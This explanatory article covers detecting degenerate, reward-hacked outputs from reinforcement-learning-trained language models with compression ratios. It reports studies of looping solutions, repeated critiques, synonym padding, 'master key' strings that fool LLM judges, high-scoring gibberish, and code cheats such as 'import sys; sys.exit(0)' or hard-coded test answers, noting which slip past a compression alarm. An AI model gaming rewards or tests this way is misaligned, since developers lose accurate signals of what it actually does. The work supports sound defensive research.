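# Using compressibility to detect degenerate outputs that satisfy a reward

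## Empty outputs, rewards and what compression measures

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning sometimes use data compression to detect outputs that score well but contain almost nothing. In this kind of training, the model writes many outputs, a program or a second model scores each one, and the training process makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Poor text can still score well. For example, a model working on a maths problem may set out a few sensible steps, repeat one sentence for several thousand words, and then state the correct answer. If the scoring program checks only the answer, the output gets full marks. An ordinary file compressor such as gzip quickly shrinks such repetitive text to a tiny fraction of its size.

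*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), on the company Zyphra's training of a small reasoning model, describes long, repetitive outputs that end in a "technically correct" answer. Without a further check, the model would learn from the whole output as a success.

### Why a loop can earn reward

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next token, and they call one complete output a *rollout*. Each rollout gets a *reward*, which is a single number, and training changes the policy so that the average reward goes up. For tasks with checkable answers, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as

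J(θ) = E[ r(o, a) ]

Here o is the output, a is a reference answer, r is the reward, θ is the model's adjustable numbers, and E is the average over the training questions and the outputs the policy produces for them. The text of the output affects the formula only through r, so if r does not depend on some property of the text, the output can lose that property without lowering the formula's value.

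The reward usually comes from a reward model or a verifier. A *reward model* is a second model that stands in for human judgement. It learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and then gives any new response a single score (Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). A *verifier* checks whether a final answer or result is correct. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), which compares training methods for maths, uses a default verifier that reads the last number in the final boxed expression, or the last number anywhere in the output if there is no box. Three thousand words of repetition before the box would therefore not affect the verdict. Without a box, even a loop that runs into the length limit can pass if its last number happens to be right. The paper also runs a strict verifier that requires a box,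 and counts an evaluation as "drifted" when the default accuracy exceeds the strict accuracy by more than 0.1.

Training reinforces the loop itself because of how it assigns credit. Suppose the policy writes four rollouts for one hard question. Three give wrong answers and score 0. The fourth loops for 3,000 words, ends with the right answer and scores 1. A common method called leave-one-out, which *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) adapts for its own experiments, subtracts the average of the other rewards from each reward. The looping rollout gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong rollout gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. In its original form, the method applies a rollout's result to all its tokens, so training makes every token in the looping rollout more likely, including the repeated ones.

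This need not make loops spread. If they appear as often in wrong rollouts as in right ones, the updates for and against them roughly cancel. Loops can spread when repetition is correlated with reward, for instance because the reward depends on length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with such a reward. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The reward favored length more strongly when accuracy was low, which is also when the model had the least useful reasoning to add.

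Reward models can produce the same result without a verifier. *Linking Process to Outcome* reports training runs in which a reward model scored each step of a solution. With two existing designs of reward model, the reward rose quickly while the outputs filled with repetition and accuracy on maths tests fell. In one printed example, the problem is to find the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence whose fourth and sixth terms add up to 18, and the answer is 81. The model correctly works out that the fifth term is 9, makes a mistake in the next step, and then repeats "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" line after line until only fragments such as "Let9" remain.

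*Reward hacking* means gaining reward through a flaw in how it is computed instead of by doing the intended task. Wang and colleagues trace the flaw to a gap between what developers want and the proxy they can measure. Any workable proxy discards information, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can get the same score. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a similar point about rewards for final answers. Such rewards don't distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by guessing and checking, and under them guessing always beats giving up. The paper presents this as a conjecture about why models hack and doesn't run the training experiment that would test it.

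A *degenerate output* has little or no useful content for its length or task. Only some degenerate outputs are reward hacks, and a loop that earns zero reward is not one. A short, readable answer that the model guessed can be a reward hack even though its text looks normal. The maths solution with a loop in the middle may be an honest attempt that contains a very large amount of useless text.

The usual training charts do not help tell these apart. Washbourne and colleagues point out that the reward, and the standard measure of how far the policy has moved from an earlier version of itself, show how the optimisation is going and not what the rollouts contain. A program has to check the text itself, because there are far too many rollouts for people to read.

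### From repeated passages to a number

A *lossless compressor* shortens data in a way that lets a matching program restore the original exactly. Most popular ones descend from LZ77, an algorithm by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, describe its core as a search for earlier copies. When the compressor reaches a passage that has already occurred, it replaces it with a pointer to the earlier occurrence.

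The sentence "The answer is seven." has 21 characters with a space after it, so 1,000 repetitions have 21,000. The compressor writes the first 21 characters unchanged and can then replace the rest with one instruction to go back 21 characters and copy 20,979. The copy can be much longer than the passage it starts from because the decompressor copies one character at a time and can therefore read characters it has just written. Real programs limit the length of a single copy, so they need several dozen instructions, and they look for copies only within a *window* of recent text. The compressed file is still less than 1 per cent of the original size.

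That percentage is the *compression ratio*, the compressed size divided by the original size. A low ratio means the text is repetitive. Some papers use the inverse, so their ratio of 10 is 0.1 here. Hurwitz and colleagues report that gzip compresses 1 GB of Wikipedia to about 323 MB, a ratio of 0.32. Ordinary prose has a similar ratio, while text that repeats a short phrase over and over has a ratio near zero.

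Pointers are only part of the saving. The rest comes from giving common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. Imagine a source that produces the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. A fixed code needs 2 bits per letter. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 needs 1 bit for A, 2 for B and 3 for C or D, which averages out at 1.75 bits. In general the ideal *code length* for a symbol with probability p is −log₂ p bits, and the average of this over the source is its *entropy*:

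H = −Σ p log₂ p

Claude Shannon proved that no lossless code can average fewer bits per letter than the source's entropy. A code designed for the wrong probabilities does worse. One designed for four equally common letters uses 2 bits per letter on this source, a quarter of a bit more than necessary.

Anything that predicts text can also compress it. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the code length of a text under that model is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. After a loop has repeated a few times, the model may give each next token a probability of 0.99. Each of those tokens takes about 0.0145 bits, so a thousand of them need less than two bytes. Both gzip and a language model can therefore give a loop a very short code, gzip by copying and the language model by prediction.

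### What a low ratio proves, and what a high one does not

Entropy is a property of a source, not of an individual text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with coin flips. Under a fair-coin model, a run of all 1s has the same probability, and so the same code length, as any particular jumbled sequence of the same length, but only the run of 1s has an obvious pattern. A developer judging a single rollout therefore needs a measure that applies to individual strings.

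The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A 21,000-character string that repeats "The answer is seven." has low complexity, because a line of Python with fewer than 40 characters will print it. A string of 21,000 random characters almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string. The choice of programming language matters little, since switching languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

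No program can compute K. The obvious method is to run every shorter program and see whether one of them prints x, but some of those programs never stop, and there is no general way of telling which. What anyone can do is bound K from above. A compressed file together with its decompressor is itself a program that prints the original, so

K(x) ≤ compressed size of x + a constant

where the constant is the size of the decompressor. This inequality runs in one direction only, and everything that a compression alarm can establish depends on that.

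Successful compression proves that a text is regular, and anyone can check the short description by decompressing it. Such regularity is very unlikely to arise by chance, because there are few short strings to serve as descriptions. Finzi and colleagues state that, of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 2ᶜ have a description at least c bits shorter than themselves. For a saving of 100 bits, that is less than one in 10³⁰.

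Highly regular text can still be useful. A multiplication table, for example, may be exactly what the user asked for. Compressibility alone can't show whether repetitive text is worthless, because that depends on the task.

Failed compression proves nothing of the kind. The standard example is the digits of pi. A text file stores each digit as an 8-bit character. There are ten digits, they occur about equally often, and ten equally likely symbols need log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits each, so a good code for single digits brings the ratio down to about 0.42. At that point gzip is stuck, because the digits contain no useful repeats. But a program of a few lines prints as many digits of pi as anyone could want. The true complexity of the first million digits is tiny, and gzip gives no hint of it. (The example also shows that a ratio needs a baseline. A figure of 0.42 looks like respectable compression,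 and all of it comes from the small alphabet.)

Better compressors narrow the gap between compressed size and Kolmogorov complexity. The best program that Hurwitz and colleagues list uses neural networks and compresses the Wikipedia file to about 97 MB, compared with 323 MB for gzip. More than two thirds of gzip's output was therefore regularity that gzip could not find. Even the best compressors cannot close the gap completely, though. A cryptographic random-number generator is a short program that turns a short secret seed into a long string. If such generators are secure, as cryptographers believe, no reasonably fast algorithm can tell their output from real noise, and Finzi and colleagues show that efficient compression of the output is then nearly impossible. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is still at most the length of the seed plus a constant.

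An output that repeats a short sentence thousands of times cannot have a normal gzip compression ratio, such as 0.4, because repetition is the one pattern the compressor is sure to find. A normal ratio therefore rules out that failure, but it does not show whether the text is any good.

### Why more complexity does not mean more content

Content does not rise steadily with complexity, so a developer cannot simply prefer outputs that are hard to compress. A string of one repeated letter has almost no complexity and a string of random letters has as much as its length allows, but both are empty. Washbourne and colleagues note that one could arguably filter out both ends of the range. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the range with pictures. A plain colour gradient contains very little information of any sort, while a photograph of an animal contains a lot of structure. Shuffling the photograph's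 pixels gives an image with high information content from which nobody can learn anything.

Complexity alone cannot identify meaningful text, even within a middle range, because strings of equal complexity can differ completely in structure. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) compares a random string of n bits with a string that records, for every program shorter than n bits, whether that program ever stops. The second string has 2ⁿ − 1 bits, about a million if n is 20, yet its complexity is also close to n, because it can be rebuilt from the number of programs that stop, which takes about n bits to write down. Given that number, one can run all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, then mark the others as never stopping. The random string has no structure, while the other contains the answers to many hard mathematical questions.

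Theorists have proposed measures that try to capture this difference. Moshe Koppel's *sophistication* separates the structure of a string from its accidental detail. It describes the string x by a program p and some data d, where p must give a result for any data whatever and p applied to d must print x. The pair must also be nearly as short as possible:

|p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c

where the vertical bars mean length and c is a small allowance. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that meets these conditions. For a repeated letter, p is a trivial loop. For random noise, p is the equally trivial instruction "print the data", and all the bulk goes into d. Both come out near zero, as they should.

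Unlike sophistication, which measures length, Charles Bennett's *logical depth* measures the time needed to produce x by a program at most c bits longer than the shortest one. Noise is shallow because its shortest program more or less contains the string and prints it at once. A repeated letter is also shallow, as is anything else that a short program can produce quickly. A string is deep if all its short descriptions take a long time to unpack. Antunes and colleagues prove that the two measures nearly coincide after a suitable conversion of running times into program lengths, which suggests that both capture a real property of strings.

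Neither measure gives developers a test they can run. Both depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so neither is computable, and they lack even a useful one-sided bound like the one gzip gives for K. Gregory Chaitin proved that in any given formal system, no specific string can be proved to have complexity above a certain limit. In typical set-ups, that limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. Finzi and colleagues conclude that highly sophisticated strings exist, but that no specific string can be proved to be one.

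Sophistication is also unstable. Antunes and colleagues show that, for infinitely many strings, loosening the allowance slightly, from c to c plus a multiple of log c, lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. Such strings have no single sophistication value. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that some highly organised things have little logical depth, because their organisation lies in a long description rather than a long computation.

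Even a computable version of either measure would take only the string as input and ignore the question, which matters for rewards. A deep and sophisticated answer to the wrong question would score as well as one to the right question.

Finzi and colleagues' *epiplexity* is the most practical relative of these ideas. They limit the computing time available and look for the program P that minimises its own length plus the expected code length of the data under P. The length of P is the epiplexity, and the remaining code length counts as noise. Simple alternating patterns and uniform noise both have values close to zero. Researchers can estimate epiplexity for real data by training a neural network and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss, where the loss is the network's average code length per token. But epiplexity is defined for a distribution, not a single string,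 and in practice the data are a whole training set. Each estimate also takes at least one training run. Epiplexity can therefore help somebody choose between datasets, but it cannot be used to check whether a particular rollout is a loop.

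## Which empty outputs earn reward, and which of them compress

A developer who wants to check individual rollouts has to fall back on the plain compression ratio. How well it works depends on which empty outputs earn a high reward. A loop can shrink to a hundredth of its size, but padded prose compresses like any other prose, and a one-character answer gets larger when compressed.

Of the training studies below, only the one on loops measured compression. The other ratios are estimates based on the compression method shared by gzip and zlib, a widely used compression library.

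### Loops that a teacher model rewards

In *on-policy distillation*, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". The student writes a solution to a problem. The teacher then reads it and gives, for every token, the probability it would have assigned to that token at that point. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, trained students this way on maths problems. Each token has its own reward:

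r = log π_T − log π_θ

Here π_T is the teacher's probability for the token and π_θ is the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.25, the reward is −0.69 (using natural logarithms), and training makes the token less likely. If the student gives it 0.90 and the teacher 0.99, the reward is about +0.10, and training makes the token more likely. The reward does not depend on whether the final answer is right.

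A token's code length is minus the logarithm of its probability, so r is the student's code length for the token minus the teacher's. The student therefore earns reward for text that the teacher can compress better than the student can. Loops fit this description well because a strong teacher gives them a very short code, even if it would never start a loop itself.

The training logs are consistent with this. When loops took over, both models' probabilities for the student's tokens rose sharply, but the teacher's rose more, so the average reward per token jumped. Luo and colleagues also found that repetitive tokens earned more reward than regular ones throughout training, and about 4 to 9 times as much on average after the collapse.

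That extra reward has little effect while loops are rare. If repetitive tokens make up 1 per cent of the text and each earns 4 to 9 times as much reward as a regular token, they account for 4 to 8 per cent of the total reward. After the collapse they made up roughly 30 per cent of the text, and the same calculation gives 63 to 79 per cent. Each update then mostly trains the student to keep looping, so the next batch contains more loops.

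To track repetition, Luo and colleagues compressed the last 10,000 characters of each rollout with zlib. They flagged the rollout if the compressed text was less than a tenth of its original size (a compression ratio below 0.10). Rollouts shorter than 10,000 characters did not count as repetitive. They separately recorded how many rollouts hit the length limit before the student had finished.

At first, the flagged share stayed near zero and accuracy on held-out maths problems improved. Then, within about 30 training steps, the flagged share rose to between 0.3 and 0.6, most rollouts ran into the length limit, and held-out accuracy dropped. This happened in all three student–teacher pairs, although the teacher and the reward formula stayed the same throughout. Someone reading a few samples every hundred steps could easily have missed the transition.

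The flag probably misses some loops. If ordinary text has a ratio of about 0.4 and a loop has one near zero, a stretch that is half of each has a ratio near 0.2. The ratio falls below 0.10 only when the loop fills about three quarters of the 10,000 characters, so a rollout isn't flagged if the student starts looping shortly before the length limit. This may partly explain why the share of rollouts that hit the limit rose much higher than the flagged share.

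Luo and colleagues used the ratio only to monitor training. To stop the collapse, they mixed in complete, correct solutions and penalised the student for moving too far from its starting point. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 28.9 to 36.1 per cent for a student with 1.5 billion parameters and from 43.8 to 47.6 per cent for one with 7 billion. Repetition stayed near zero in one of the pairs they plotted and rose slightly towards the end in another.

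### Repeated critiques

Repetition can also earn reward because of how a reward counts items. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that compares two responses, writes critiques of them and names the better one. Developers use such models to reward other models, but this one was itself trained with a reward. It got 1 point for naming the response that people preferred, plus a bonus if its critiques were similar enough to critiques people had written.

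The team first measured similarity by *recall*, the share of the human critiques that also appeared among the model's. Extra critiques cannot lower recall, and the model learned to write far too many. The team then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the model's critiques that match a human one. This worked for longer, but late in extended runs the model learned to repeat identical critiques. Its outputs became very long, and the bonus kept rising while the reward for naming the better response fell.

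Repetition could have earned reward because the scorer counted repeated points. Suppose the human made two points, and the model makes one of them along with two irrelevant ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40, below the 0.5 that the bonus required. If the model repeats its one good point four more times and the scorer counts every copy, five of seven critiques match. Precision rises to 5/7 and F1 to 0.59, so the model gets the bonus without adding a new point.

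To fix this, the team instructed the language model that computes the similarity to check first for repeated arguments. A compressor can detect verbatim repetition with much less compute. The compression ratio of a repeated passage is roughly the ratio of a single copy divided by the number of copies. A 500-character critique with a ratio of 0.5 has a ratio a little above 0.10 after five copies and near 0.03 after twenty. Luo and colleagues' threshold would therefore pass the five copies in the worked example and flag the twenty. It would also pass any number of copies if the model reworded the critique each time, whereas a language model could still recognise the argument.

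### Lists of synonyms

Such rewording happened in a study of emotion recognition. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to watch a video clip and list the emotions of the person in it, without a fixed vocabulary. Since "joyful" should count as correct when the reference list has "happy", the scoring program merges words before it compares the lists. It reduces "happiness" and "happier" to "happy", replaces synonyms with a single word, and then groups related emotions using emotion wheels, charts that place specific feelings under broader ones. After that, it removes duplicates and computes F1 on what remains.

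Because of the merging, adding synonyms didn't lower the score. If the reference list is "happy, surprised", the answer "happy" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. The answer "happy, joyful, glad, cheerful, delighted" scores the same, because it collapses to one item. An extra word might also match a group that the model had missed and raise recall. The model learned to produce long lists of redundant emotion words.

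Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 when the list is longer than the reference. With three reference words and nine predicted ones, the mildest factor is log 3 / log 9, or 1/2, the middle one is 3/9, and the strictest is 1/7. All three stopped the overlong lists. The benchmark score was 68.39 without a penalty, 68.05 with the mildest, 67.79 with the middle one and 67.60 with the strictest, so the padding had added less than one point. The strictest penalty also caused what the paper calls reward degradation, and the researchers preferred the other two.

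An alarm for low compression ratios would have missed this output. A list of different words contains few repeated strings apart from commas and endings such as "-ful", and a short list gives the compressor little earlier text to match. A reasonable guess for the ratio is between 0.6 and 0.9, higher than for a page of normal prose. The words are redundant in meaning, but zlib compares only their bytes. A language model used as a compressor would shrink the list somewhat more, since another word for happiness is fairly predictable after "joyful, cheerful, delighted".

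### Answers with almost no text

Some rewarded outputs are nearly empty. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. Their verifier was a language model that received the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, with openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and no solution after them. The verifier consistently accepted them.

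The researchers then tried ten such strings, which they call "master keys", on a range of judge models and five sets of questions. None of the strings answers a question, so every yes from a judge is a false positive. The table gives the percentage of false positives for two of the strings on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the average over all ten strings and five sets.

| Judge | Colon, GSM8K | "Thought process:", GSM8K | Overall average |
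|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 89.2 | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (the verifier in the collapsed run) | 90.8 | 90.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 21.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1 | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.0 | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-o1 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 6.0 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained by the researchers) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Their failures are erratic. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a colon as the answer to 15.0 per cent of the GSM8K problems but 53.6 per cent of those in MATH, a harder set. On a set of competition problems, one model built specifically as a verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0 per cent of the time and "Solution" 0.1 per cent of the time. A developer who tested a judge on only a few junk strings could easily miss the ones it accepts.

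Two defences gave mixed results. Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. The overall average fell from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, worked much better for maths. On GSM8K, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6 per cent to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to know the question, it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent.

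Retraining the judge worked best. The researchers took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000 examples, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually introduces the solution without carrying out any of it. They labelled these sentences "no", added them to the original examples, and trained two judges on the combined set. The smaller judge had a false positive rate of at most 2.9 per cent for any of the ten test strings on any question set, even though none of those strings had appeared in its training data. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply learned to output "no" more often.

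Compression makes these very short outputs larger, so their ratios of compressed to original size are high. Zlib adds 6 bytes to every file and needs a few bits to mark where the data begin and end. A single colon therefore becomes 9 bytes, a ratio of 9, and the 16 characters of "Thought process:" become 24 bytes, a ratio of 1.5. An alarm for low ratios would miss both, and a gate that zeroes the reward of flagged outputs would leave their reward unchanged. A minimum length catches them without compression. Compressing all the responses in a batch together can also help, because if the policy answers every question with "Solution", the joined text is repetitive and its ratio is low.

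### Nonsense that outscores real answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for meaningless text that reward models score highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. On the 100 prompts they used, GPT-5's answers scored +17.48 on average, while two sets of gibberish scored +33.64 and +43.78. In the first set, 97.6 per cent of the outputs beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, and in the second set all 800 did.

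One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The gibberish response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. A second reward model from the same family, built on Qwen instead of Llama, gave average scores of +8.12 to GPT-5 and +16.86 and +14.81 to the two kinds of gibberish.

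The high-scoring gibberish is repetitive. Its printed examples repeat the same few strings with small changes. Random text is harder to compress, with random lower-case letters having a ratio of at least 0.59 on average, but it scored poorly with the reward models. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.42 with the Llama-based model, and none of them beat GPT-5. With the Qwen-based model they averaged −7.94, and 1 per cent beat GPT-5.

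This is mildly encouraging for a compression alarm. How encouraging depends on how much the repeats vary, and Zhang and colleagues did not compress their outputs. Compression ratios from about 0.1 to 0.5 seem possible, and most of that range lies above Luo and colleagues' threshold. Length matters too. For one of the two kinds of output, Zhang and colleagues truncated the outputs at various points and scored what was left. The average reward stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from around +7 to above +30 at the full 2,048. At least in that case, only long outputs earned the high reward, and these also give a compressor the most text to work with.

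The study shows that such text exists and that training on the score alone can produce it, but not how often an ordinary training run would. Developers usually start from a model that writes normal prose and penalise it for moving far from that starting point, but Zhang and colleagues left out that penalty.

### Fluent padding

Exploiting writing style, especially length, is the most common problem and the hardest to detect by compression. Wang and colleagues put it first among the forms of reward hacking in their survey. Longer responses tend to get higher ratings, and some evaluators score a longer chain of reasoning higher even when the logic is the same.

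*RLAR* (2026), which builds reward systems for several tasks at once, reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30 per cent longer than models that got part of their reward from fixed rules. Length alone does not prove padding, since a longer answer may contain more information.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to showing that the extra text was worthless. A *rubric* is a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and the reward depends on how many items a judge ticks off. Strong judges preferred the trained model to the model it started from when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the starting model when they compared whole answers without it. The judges had applied the rubric correctly, but it rewarded completeness and explicit coverage more directly than it penalised verbosity, irrelevance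 and factual drift. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which models pad their responses to satisfy "completeness" items without adding substance.

This sort of padding would barely change the zlib compression ratio. If a 3,000-character answer has a ratio of 0.45, and 30 per cent more text is added as filler with a ratio of 0.35 because it reuses stock phrases, the ratio of the whole answer falls to 0.43. Honest answers to different questions differ by more than that. The padding consists of normal sentences, and the policy isn't disguising anything, as it might by adding junk text after a correct answer.

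Training on a reward can leave only a small trace of repetition in a model's stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model with a fixed rubric as a baseline for their own method. Its reward climbed steadily to near the maximum, but its win rate against the original model showed no consistent improvement. Some stories contained stray fragments that were not English, such as a string of symbols in the middle of a sentence. A score for repeated word sequences rose by 18 per cent, from 11.51 to 13.58. That difference is real when averaged over many stories, but in a single story it would be very hard to distinguish from a writer's fondness for certain phrases. It is also far below the tenfold compression that marks a loop. The stories still had some merit, since the model won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with the original on one benchmark.

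### Programs that pass the tests without doing the task

For code, comparing a solution's description length with the typical length of honest solutions fails to identify cheats. Suppose, for example, that the task is to write a Python function that decides whether a number is prime. The honest solution tries every possible divisor up to the square root and takes seven lines, about 150 characters.

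The shortest cheat is a program that ends at once and reports success:

`import sys; sys.exit(0)`

If the grader loads this file and checks only whether the process ended normally, no tests run and the grader counts them all as passed. The program is 23 characters long, so short that zlib makes it larger, as it does with "Thought process:".

A policy that can read the tests can also copy the answers into a table. With 1,000 six-digit test numbers, the table has entries such as "104729: True" and is around 14,000 characters long, almost a hundred times the length of the honest program. Its compression ratio under zlib would probably be near 0.3, which is common for ordinary source code. The words "True" and "False" and the punctuation compress very well, but each entry also contains about 20 bits of unpredictable digits, which alone keep the ratio above 0.17.

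So one cheat is much shorter than the honest program, and the other, the table, is much longer. But a table can also be short. If the tests cover only 4, 7, 9 and 13, the whole function body can be `return n in (7, 13)`, which is shorter than the honest version. A rule that prefers short programs would penalise the large table but favour the other two cheats. A rule that prefers long programs would do the reverse and also reward padding.

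The theory is still partly right. Given the test numbers, the honest program is a compressed form of the table, because its 150 characters reproduce all 1,000 answers, as well as the answers for every other number. The large table is long because it leaves out the rule that generates its contents. But zlib cannot find that rule, just as gzip cannot find the rule behind the digits of pi. Running a submitted program on numbers that the policy has not seen exposes the table without a compressor.

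The table below lists the kinds of empty output. The ratios assume that zlib compresses each output separately, and "alarm" means a check for ratios below about 0.10.

| Kind of output | Example | Expected ratio | Does a low-ratio alarm catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Maths solutions that repeat until the length limit (Luo and colleagues) | Near 0.01 for a pure loop | Yes, if the loop fills most of the text measured |
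| Repeated item | Identical critiques (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | The item's own ratio divided by the number of copies | Yes, after more than about five exact copies |
| Redundant list without repeated strings | Synonyms for one emotion (Lian and colleagues) | 0.6 to 0.9 | No |
| Very short output | A colon, or "Thought process:" (Zhao and colleagues) | Above 1 | No, but a minimum length does |
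| High-scoring gibberish | Programming terms in place of a story (Zhang and colleagues) | Perhaps 0.1 to 0.5 | Only the most repetitive cases |
| Fluent padding | Answers 30 per cent longer under a GPT-5 judge (*RLAR*) | About 0.4, as for other prose | No |
| Code that exits early | A 23-character program that reports success | Above 1 | No |
| Code that stores the test answers | A table of 1,000 results | About 0.3 | No |

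## Choosing and computing a measure

The ratios in the table above are for outputs that zlib compresses whole and separately. A developer can also give the compressor only part of an output, or let it copy from other texts, and each choice changes which outputs look repetitive. Some useful measures don't use a compressor.

### What a loop costs under LZ77

LZ77, the algorithm behind gzip and zlib, reads a text from left to right. At each position it searches a window of recent text for the longest passage that matches what comes next. If it finds one, it writes how far back the passage starts and how many symbols to copy, then skips the symbols the copy covers. If it finds none, it writes the next symbol unchanged (a *literal*) and moves forward by one.

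A copy may overlap its own source, so one instruction can cover many repetitions of "The answer is seven." The decompressor in the programming language Go handles such copies in a separate step.

LZSS, a variant from 1982, puts a one-bit flag in front of each item to mark it as a literal or a copy. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, give its costs, with logarithms to base 2:

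copy of L symbols from D symbols back: log L + log D + 1 bits

literal from an alphabet A: log |A| + 1 bits

Here |A| is the number of different symbols, and the 1 in each formula is the flag. The formula for a copy gives a slightly smaller size than a real file would need, because a decompressor also needs information about where one number ends and the next begins.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens (131,072), so each token takes 17 bits uncompressed. It writes a passage of 20 different tokens 50 times, which makes 1,000 tokens, or 17,000 bits. The first 20 tokens are literals at 18 bits each, or 360 bits in total. A single copy with L = 980 and D = 20 covers the rest and takes 9.9 + 4.3 + 1, or about 15 bits. The total is 375 bits and the compression ratio is 0.02. If the model instead writes 1,000 unrelated tokens, each is a literal, so the total is 18,000 bits and the ratio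 is 1.06.

Nearly all of the loop's compressed length comes from its first passage, and another 50 repetitions would add one bit. Without overlapping copies, the compressor has to copy 20 tokens, then 40, then 80 and so on, but the total is still only about 446 bits and the ratio 0.03.

The related algorithm LZ78 takes much longer to exploit a loop. It cuts the text into phrases, each consisting of an earlier phrase plus one more symbol. *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms* (Ding, Gorle and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 00011001, which LZ78 splits into 0, 00, 1, 10 and 01. LZ77 encodes a token repeated 1,000 times as one literal and one copy, but LZ78 needs 45 phrases, because each phrase can be only one token longer than the last. LZ78's strong theoretical guarantees hold as a sequence grows without limit, but a rollout may be only a few thousand tokens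 long.

Zlib uses a form of LZ77 that works on bytes and looks back at most 32 kilobytes. Zlib's description of the algorithm limits each copy to 258 bytes. Zlib then gives common literals, lengths and distances short codes. The copy limit sets a floor on the ratio. Each copy needs at least one bit for its length and one for its distance, so two bits can represent at most 258 bytes, or 2,064 bits. That is a factor of 1,032, which zlib gives as the theoretical maximum, and a ratio of just under 0.001. Deutsch's *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* reports that English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3, a ratio of 0.33 to 0.40.

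### Settings that change the ratio

The 1,000 unrelated tokens had a ratio of 1.06 because the calculation treated tokens as symbols. Zlib would give the same output a lower ratio. Even when data will not compress at all, zlib can store them unchanged, with an overhead of about 0.03 per cent for long inputs according to its *Technical Details*. If the developer passes it the text, zlib can also save space by giving common letters shorter codes. If the developer passes it the token numbers, a common format stores each one in 32 bits although it carries only 17 bits of information, so perfect compression would give a ratio of 0.53 without a single repeat. A threshold chosen for text therefore does not carry over to token numbers.

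The window has to be longer than the loop's period, the distance from one copy to the next. At about four characters per token, a 32-kilobyte window holds roughly 8,000 tokens of English, which is enough for most loops. Ginart and colleagues use a window of 512 tokens, so a repeated 600-token passage adds as much to the compressed size the tenth time as the first. Long periods do occur in reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model counting the eight-digit numbers that are divisible by 22 and use each of the digits 1 to 8 once. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, restarted the analysis, and made the same mistake again several times.

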